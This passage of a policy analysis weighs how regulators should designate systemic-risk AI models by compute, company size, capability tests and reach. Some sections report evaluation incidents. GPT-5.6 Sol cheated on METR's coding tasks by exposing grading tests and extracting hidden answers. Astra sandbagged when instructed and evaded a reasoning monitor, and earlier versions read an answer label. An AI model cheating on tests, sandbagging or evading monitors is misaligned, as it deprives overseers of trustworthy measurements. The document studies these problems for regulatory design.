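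Recital 111 refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", so a developer could claim that training after release does not count. The Commission's wider reading is more sensible, because otherwise a developer could release a model early and do much of the training later without having it counted.

#### Modification by another company

The Commission generally regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Model A and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense model. The second figure is above the EU threshold. The Commission chose a proportion because adding the same data to a larger model takes more compute.

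A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. A modification could turn a model without systemic risk into one with it. If a company added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to Model A, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, because the count includes the compute used to train the original model.

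The Commission admits that few modifications today use enough compute to meet the one-third test. The test can also miss some dangerous changes, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may take very little compute but change the risk a great deal. An authority could still act in such a case, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, it would have to detect the change by some means other than compute.

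### The thresholds in EU and US law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks and covers developments up to June 2026. The table compares the US tests, as the paper describes them, with the EU's.

| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer's annual revenue of $500 million | Signed September 2025 |
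| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Signed December 2025 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Bill |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | More than $5 million of compute for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months | Bill |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million of compute for the model | Vetoed September 2024 |

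California's SB 53 treats any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

Illinois has also approved a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the New York and Illinois laws among those that California inspired. This suggests that SB 315 uses a test of compute and revenue, but CSIS does not give its thresholds.

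The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which CSIS says remains the reference point for most of the state bills. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that level especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

SB 1047's drafters added the $100 million condition after critics objected that ordinary models would exceed 10^26 FLOP as compute got cheaper. On the H100 assumptions used above, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million when an hour on one chip costs about $1.78. At any lower price, a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model.

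New York's legislators went through a similar process. An earlier version of the RAISE Act used the $100 million condition and had a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Distilled models are trained on the outputs of a larger model. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 probably prompted this category. The final text dropped the category, which CSIS considers understandable because a rule that named distillation would miss small but powerful models made in other ways.

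### How many models cross each threshold

According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2026, three notable models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so about eighteen would be above the EU threshold. CSIS concludes that California's test would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI.

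That conclusion is doubtful because Epoch AI can count a model only if it has enough information to estimate the compute, and many developers no longer publish it. All three models above 10^26 FLOP date from 2025. The list does not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider government reviews of the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. Mythos may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, or there may be no good public estimate. The true counts are probably higher, and a regulator with the power to demand the figures could get them from developers instead of relying on estimates.

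The number of models above the EU threshold is likely to grow quickly. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. This seems plausible, because a training run that reaches the threshold might cost as little as $11 million.

### Where training compute misleads

Critics of compute thresholds mainly object that training is becoming more efficient, that models can do more of their reasoning at run time, that small models can learn from large ones, and that newer models can be better than older ones trained with more compute. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in efficiency and reinforcement learning cast doubt on the EU's method before anyone had properly applied it.

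#### Efficiency gains

People often confuse two kinds of progress that affect the compute threshold differently. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold covers models that are no longer close to the frontier. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability level with less compute, so models with dangerous abilities can appear below the threshold.

Better training methods and larger training runs call for opposite changes to the compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then need only 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. An authority would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger, but raise it to cover only the most advanced models, because the largest training runs keep growing.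 The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares models with one another.

#### Reasoning at run time

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and its smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that models like these do better when they spend longer on a problem, even with no change to their training.

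Model A can use far more compute to answer a question without crossing the threshold. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model works through 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses about 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much. It may solve harder problems as a result, but its training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same is true if a company runs several hundred copies together and divides a task among them.

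The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward training compute, which weakens part of this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean only the compute a developer uses before reinforcement learning and other later stages. They report estimates that those stages had grown from about 1% of the total to between 10% and 20%, so a threshold that ignored them would miss a growing share. The remaining objections are that reinforcement learning may add more capability per operation than earlier methods did, and that no training threshold can account for what happens at run time.

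#### Distillation

The Commission's exclusion of the larger model's training greatly reduces the compute counted for a student model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of private training material for a 30-billion-parameter student model (again, invented figures). Writing the material takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on it takes 3.6 × 10^23. The student's total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold. If the larger model's own training counted, it would be 3.8 × 10^25.

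If the training material were publicly accessible, the student's count would fall to 3.6 × 10^23. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. This exclusion makes the compute figure a very poor measure of how much a student has learned from a stronger model.

Under the opposite rule, where every student model inherited its teacher's full training compute, even a tiny model that could only summarise emails might count as a model with systemic risk.

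#### Newer models that used less compute

The o-series is the best evidence that a newer model can be more capable with less training compute. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at around 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that the figure may be wrong. If the figure is right and the model is dense, o1-mini would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, around eleven times as many as the dense model in the earlier example. It would have needed only about 17 trillion to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. It could therefore have crossed the EU threshold while remaining far below California's.

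Epoch AI's list is weak evidence of the same thing. OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-4.5, and none of them appears on the list above 10^26, but missing estimates could explain that equally well.

### Compute as a first filter

These objections are serious if compute alone decides which models are systemically important, but less so if it only decides which developers have to report their models to a regulator. The EU's rules partly work this way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can present benchmark results and other evidence that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold using other criteria, including their number of users.

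The US laws are less flexible. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them. The final version dropped even that provision. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same criticism applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

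If compute is only a filter, it is better to set the threshold too low than too high. A developer whose harmless model is above the threshold can submit evidence and ask for an exemption, but if a dangerous model is below it, the developer has no duty to notify anyone and the authority may first hear of the model after an incident. The EU's procedure adds unnecessarily to the burden of a low threshold, because developers must comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers their evidence. Briefly suspending the more burdensome duties for models that are plainly behind the frontier would make a low threshold easier to defend.

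Ball and Ramakrishnan would answer that regulators have few technical experts and should not spend those experts' time on ordinary models. That is a good reason to limit the list's growth, but an office that cannot read evidence about a few dozen models is probably also too small to supervise the most dangerous ones.

### Proposals to change the EU threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

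The Commission has been under pressure to use this power for more than a year. In July 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold along with giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader simplification of digital law.

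The European Commission proposed its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. CCIA, a technology lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by MLex. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but Bertuzzi found that it still had not committed to doing so.

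The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* postpone the rules for high-risk systems and ban apps that create fake nude images, but they do not change the compute threshold. No delegated act appears to have changed it either, so the threshold was apparently still the original 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

Raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match California's, but the threshold would no longer cover about fifteen of the eighteen models in Epoch AI's count. That would be hard to justify while the Commission gives low priority to developing other criteria, because it would weaken the main filter before a replacement was ready.

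### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer rather than its models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending counts only if the research is aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical human. They call the wording illustrative and say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

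One argument for supervising AI companies is that they resemble banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, whereas a drug can be approved as a product, since it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers are like banks in this respect because they keep changing their models and running them for customers.

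Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. A developer might use a model internally without releasing it. Company-wide rules can cover all of these cases. They also avoid arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on all the models it is training or running.

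Spending and revenue do not always pick out the same companies. The table applies three tests to invented developers.

| Developer's largest model | Annual revenue | AI research spending | EU threshold | California SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $600 million | $700 million | Below | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dense model, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | $8 billion | Above | Not covered | Covered |
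| New company's model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Above | Covered, but not as a large developer | Covered |

A revenue test can miss a new company that a spending test would cover immediately. Investors can pay for an enormous training run long before the company earns any revenue, so it may build one of the most capable models in the world and still have only California's lighter duties.

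Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection to their proposal that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none exceeds $1 billion. They reply, convincingly, that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, which spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then be inadequate, though they would still want it for the largest developers. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

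The sample wording has other problems. A $1 billion threshold has no more scientific support than one of 10^26 FLOP. Accountants would have to separate covered research from other AI work, partly by asking what the company intended to build. A developer that cut its research budget could stop being supervised after a year or two, while millions of people still used its models. A regulator that wanted to test the riskiest models would still need a way to choose them.

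For these reasons, company size works better alongside a model test than in place of one. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest a possible compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a developer's risky activities under supervision. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, comes fairly close to this. Its scope may still change, since *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

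## Designating by capability

An authority can also designate a model based on tests of what it can do. Relative tests compare the model with other models, while absolute tests check whether it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into a well-protected network. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. OpenAI's safety policy uses absolute thresholds, and in September 2026 the company announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks.

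### How each test behaves as models improve

Suppose an authority has a reliable test of hacking ability, scored from 0 to 100, and any model scoring at least 50 can break into a typical hospital's network (all figures are invented). Three developers each release a model every year and keep the old ones on sale. A relative rule covers every model within ten points of the current highest score, and an absolute rule covers every model that scores 50 or more.

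| Year | Scores of the new models | Models in scope, relative rule | Models in scope, absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55, 48, 30 (Model A) | 2 | 1 |
| 2027 | 75, 68, 50 (Model A's successor) | 2 | 4 |
| 2028 | 95, 88, 70 | 2 | 7 |

In 2027 the relative rule stops covering the model that scored 55, although that model can still break into the same hospitals. The relative rule never covers Model A's successor, which can break into them too. The absolute rule covers both, but the number of models in scope rises from one to seven in two years, so a supervisor with a fixed staff has less time for each.

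A relative test is still useful for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. New abilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, and an authority can write an absolute test only for an ability it already fears. The authority could therefore watch the leading models for unexpected abilities and base the heavier duties it imposes on absolute tests.

The absolute list does not have to grow forever. If hospitals repair the flaws that the 2026 models exploited, a model that scores 50 may no longer be able to break in. The authority could rerun the test on current hospital systems and remove models that now fail it. A model would then leave the list because it had become less dangerous, regardless of what other models had been released.

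### From a threat scenario to a pass mark

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it quantifies as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable and severe, did not exist with the tools of about 2021, and would cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy.

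Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

OpenAI bases its High threshold in biology on the risk that a model could give someone with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than 2021 tools could. Nobody can measure this by asking novices to build weapons, so OpenAI looks for the step most likely to stop them. It believes a main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that experts use to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work and compares the scores with those of human experts.

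OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | Pass mark | Basis of the pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
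| Unwritten lab knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and on a test, a refusal looks as if the model doesn't know the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of the models' ability. This puts Astra above the pass mark on the third test, so it passes three instead of two. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, leaves refused questions out of its scores.

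An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not only the pass marks, and recommends a classification, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change this.

The weakest step is turning an ability into a test. A model that answers troubleshooting questions better than most experts may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. At the Critical level, the pass marks are also uncertain. OpenAI admits that the marks for its three new biology tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not reach any of the Critical marks in biology.

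A legislator could copy this sequence but would have to detail the capability tests and specify the response to Critical models. OpenAI's policy does neither, as the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out.

The law should also omit OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A company facing careless competitors may want that freedom, but an authority can impose the same duties on every company.

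### OpenAI's classification of Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed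 the classification on 1 September, making Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in any category.

The most persuasive evidence came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

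OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts written to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that stop suspicious tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

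It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It believes Astra's safeguards are sufficient, but the 2025 framework set no standard for safeguards on Critical models, so outsiders could not use it to check that judgement.

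OpenAI has since slowed down further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release, and that the company is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

Astra shows that a developer can classify its own model strictly and act before it is certain. An authority should copy the August decision in particular, because OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the dangerous ability. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and chose the consequences. Another company, or OpenAI in worse circumstances, could decide every doubtful point leniently.

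### Problems with measuring capability

#### Cheating on the test

In June 2026, the testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

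GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests that would grade them. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
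| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

A law that designated every model with a horizon of at least 24 hours would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual rule, but would under the other two. Even under the usual rule, the interval includes 24 hours. Excluding the attempts makes the estimate far less certain because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

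The right scoring rule depends on what the authority wants to measure. If it wants to know whether a model can do a week's programming work without cheating, cheating should count as failure. Some cheating is direct evidence of hacking ability, however, because the model found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. Statutes should therefore specify the scoring rule, and testers should report cheating separately.

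METR still judged, from other test results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its interval for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was also wide, at 75 to 350 minutes, but METR judged that model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. A wide interval matters little if it is well below the threshold, as this one would be if the threshold were 24 hours.

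#### One model with two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to a test and manages its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other uses memory features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

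The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With extra reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's memory features, well above its best result without them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they suit different legal tests. A relative test needs the standard harness, so that every developer's model faces the same conditions. An absolute test needs the strongest harness that a real user or attacker could obtain, because it measures what the model could do in practice. Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead people badly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including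 in TNW's own coverage, although only the lower score came from the standard harness.

A better harness can also make a model more capable after an authority has tested it, without further training. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

#### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has already retired two tests it used for the High cyber threshold because models had saturated them. Even at the lowest reasoning effort, Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI adopted for its cyber assessment. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

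Saturation is a bigger problem for relative tests than for absolute ones. If five models all score 100%, an authority cannot tell which is the most advanced. It can still tell that all five have passed an absolute mark of 60%, though this matters only if 60% indicates danger. A law that defined the frontier by benchmark results, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, would need to give someone the power to replace the benchmarks quickly.

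High scores may also reflect memory or clues left in the test. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI responded by building a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In a biology test, some earlier versions of Astra worked out how many answers were correct from a label that the testers had left in the software. Secret and frequently updated questions reduce these problems but make it harder for a developer to check a result it disputes.

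#### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might act more carefully, which would make safety test results too optimistic, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could learn to sandbag without anyone intending it, or a developer could train it to do so to avoid designation.

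OpenAI tested sandbagging by telling Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, below a pass mark of 75%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

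Because Astra was following instructions, these results show what it can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses this and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for the previous model.

### Making capability tests more dependable

Several kinds of test are less likely to mislead than one. Multiple-choice questions, practical tasks and long expert trials fail for different reasons, so one may reveal an error in another. This helps only if the tests don't share the same source of error. A model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) could do so on all of them, and ten tests run with the same poor harness would all understate the model's ability.

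The authority could allow a safety margin for moderate uncertainty by applying the threshold to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. OpenAI adds a similar margin when it counts refusals as correct. Under METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's upper limit is 40 hours, so a 24-hour threshold would put it in scope. But the upper limit of 11,400 hours would exceed almost any threshold, so the authority needs a better test when the interval is that wide.

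Independent testers reduce the developer's control over the result, but current arrangements give them limited powers. For its June evaluation, METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model with its restrictions removed. But a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

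Government testers can also lack time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, so it is one possible source of experienced examiners. But it did not have time to finish testing whether monitors can follow Astra's reasoning when the model works as an agent.

OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deeper access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A designation law should guarantee outside organisations this kind of access, enough time to use it, and the right to publish conclusions the developer dislikes.

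An authority cannot run expert trials on every model, so it could use training compute as a first filter to choose which ones to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that developers would have an incentive to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, and compulsory testing would weaken that incentive.

Compute cannot be the only trigger. OpenAI's framework also covers smaller models and updates whose abilities improve unexpectedly, as well as major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its parameters. An authority should require new tests in the same cases.

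### Deciding when tests disagree

An authority could decide whether to designate a model by counting how many tests flag it as dangerous. Suppose there are three tests whose errors are independent, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (invented figures).

| Rule for designation | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models designated |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags the model | 0.8% | 27.1% |
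| At least two tests flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three tests flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three tests to agree would miss almost half the dangerous models. One positive result should therefore be enough to start a closer investigation, but a full designation should require stronger evidence. If the tests share a weakness and always fail together, all three rules miss 20% of dangerous models, so the first rule is no safer than the others.

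Counting also ignores the quality of the evidence, as the tests of Astra show. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra defeat an official browser release and a hardened operating system.

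Both findings can be true. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI allowed Astra to use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. Irregular's browser challenge also had an important layer of protection switched off, so success there was weaker evidence than success against the official release. The authority should give more weight to a working attack that other experts can reproduce than to several failed attempts, because such an attack proves that the ability exists, while a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions.

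On this evidence, OpenAI was right to classify Astra as Critical, though it is doubtful whether the model meets one part of the definition. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert trials OpenAI describes cover a browser and an operating system. An authority that used the same wording would have to specify how many systems it meant or expect court disputes over the number.

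High scores on written questions should count for less than working attacks, because the model may have memorised the answers or may be unable to apply them. In biology, nobody should demonstrate the full danger, so an authority will have to rely more on indirect evidence such as test scores and on controlled laboratory studies.

Suppose Model A's successor scores 50 on the hacking test, which is the pass mark, with a confidence interval from 44 to 56 (all figures are invented). The authority asks the developer for a version without safety refusals and repeats the test with a better harness. The score rises to 58, with an interval from 52 to 64. However, an outside team gives the model two days to break into five copies of hospital networks, and it fails every time.

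The authority should not average these results. For now, it should require the developer to protect the model against theft and restrict its hacking functions. It should then have the outside team repeat the trial with the better harness and more time. If the model breaks into even one network and other experts can reproduce the attack, the authority should designate it. If the model keeps failing under generous conditions, a score of 50 probably no longer predicts real break-ins, and the authority should correct the pass mark for every developer.

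## Designating by reach and dependence

An authority using only capability tests would never identify the original Model A, although forty banks use it to screen payments for fraud (all figures for Model A and its rivals are invented). To bring it into scope, the authority would have to measure its reach (how many people and businesses use it) or their dependence on it (what they could no longer do if it disappeared). The EU AI Act includes a test of reach, and financial authorities in the UK and the EU have procedures based on dependence. By early December 2026, these authorities had designated cloud, data and payments companies, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

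### The criteria in Annex XIII

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII of the Act, which lists seven criteria that the European Commission must take into account when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) training compute, or related figures such as the cost, time or energy that training took
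- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market
- (g) the number of registered end-users

Only the last two criteria measure reach. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, and it gives a number only for business users. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it could designate a model with very few users.

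Under criterion (f), the Commission presumes a high market impact once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one based on compute, which needs no Commission decision. A model with 10,000 business users enters the systemic-risk category only if the Commission designates it after an overall assessment.

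The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, also uses a threshold of 10,000, but it counts "active" business users over a year. Annex XIII omits the word "active", so a company that registered and tried the model once may still count. The threshold is also low for an economy with more than 30 million businesses, since a model could pass it with about one business in 3,000.

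Model A would not come close to meeting the presumption, because its developer has at most forty banks as customers. A tool that writes menus for 12,000 restaurants would meet it, although an outage would at worst delay their menus, which is far less harmful than leaving a bank unable to screen payments. Counting businesses makes more sense in a platform law, because companies that sell through the same app store are exposed to its terms in much the same way.

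Article 51, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, also gives the Commission no level of impact with which to compare an outage of Model A. The model needs capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) sets out only capabilities, so the developer could dispute whatever comparison the Commission chose. Defining impact by the critical services that an outage would stop would be more helpful than changing the number of business users.

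### Critical third parties in finance

A critical third party is a supplier that financial authorities may oversee directly because many financial firms depend on it. Authorities in the UK and the EU look at how important the supplier's services are (materiality), how many firms use them (concentration), and how easily those firms could replace them (substitutability).

#### The UK rules

Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* explains that section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party. The Treasury can do this when a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how material the services are to essential financial activities, and how many firms use them and of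 what type. The regulators also consider how easily the services could be replaced when they advise the Treasury.

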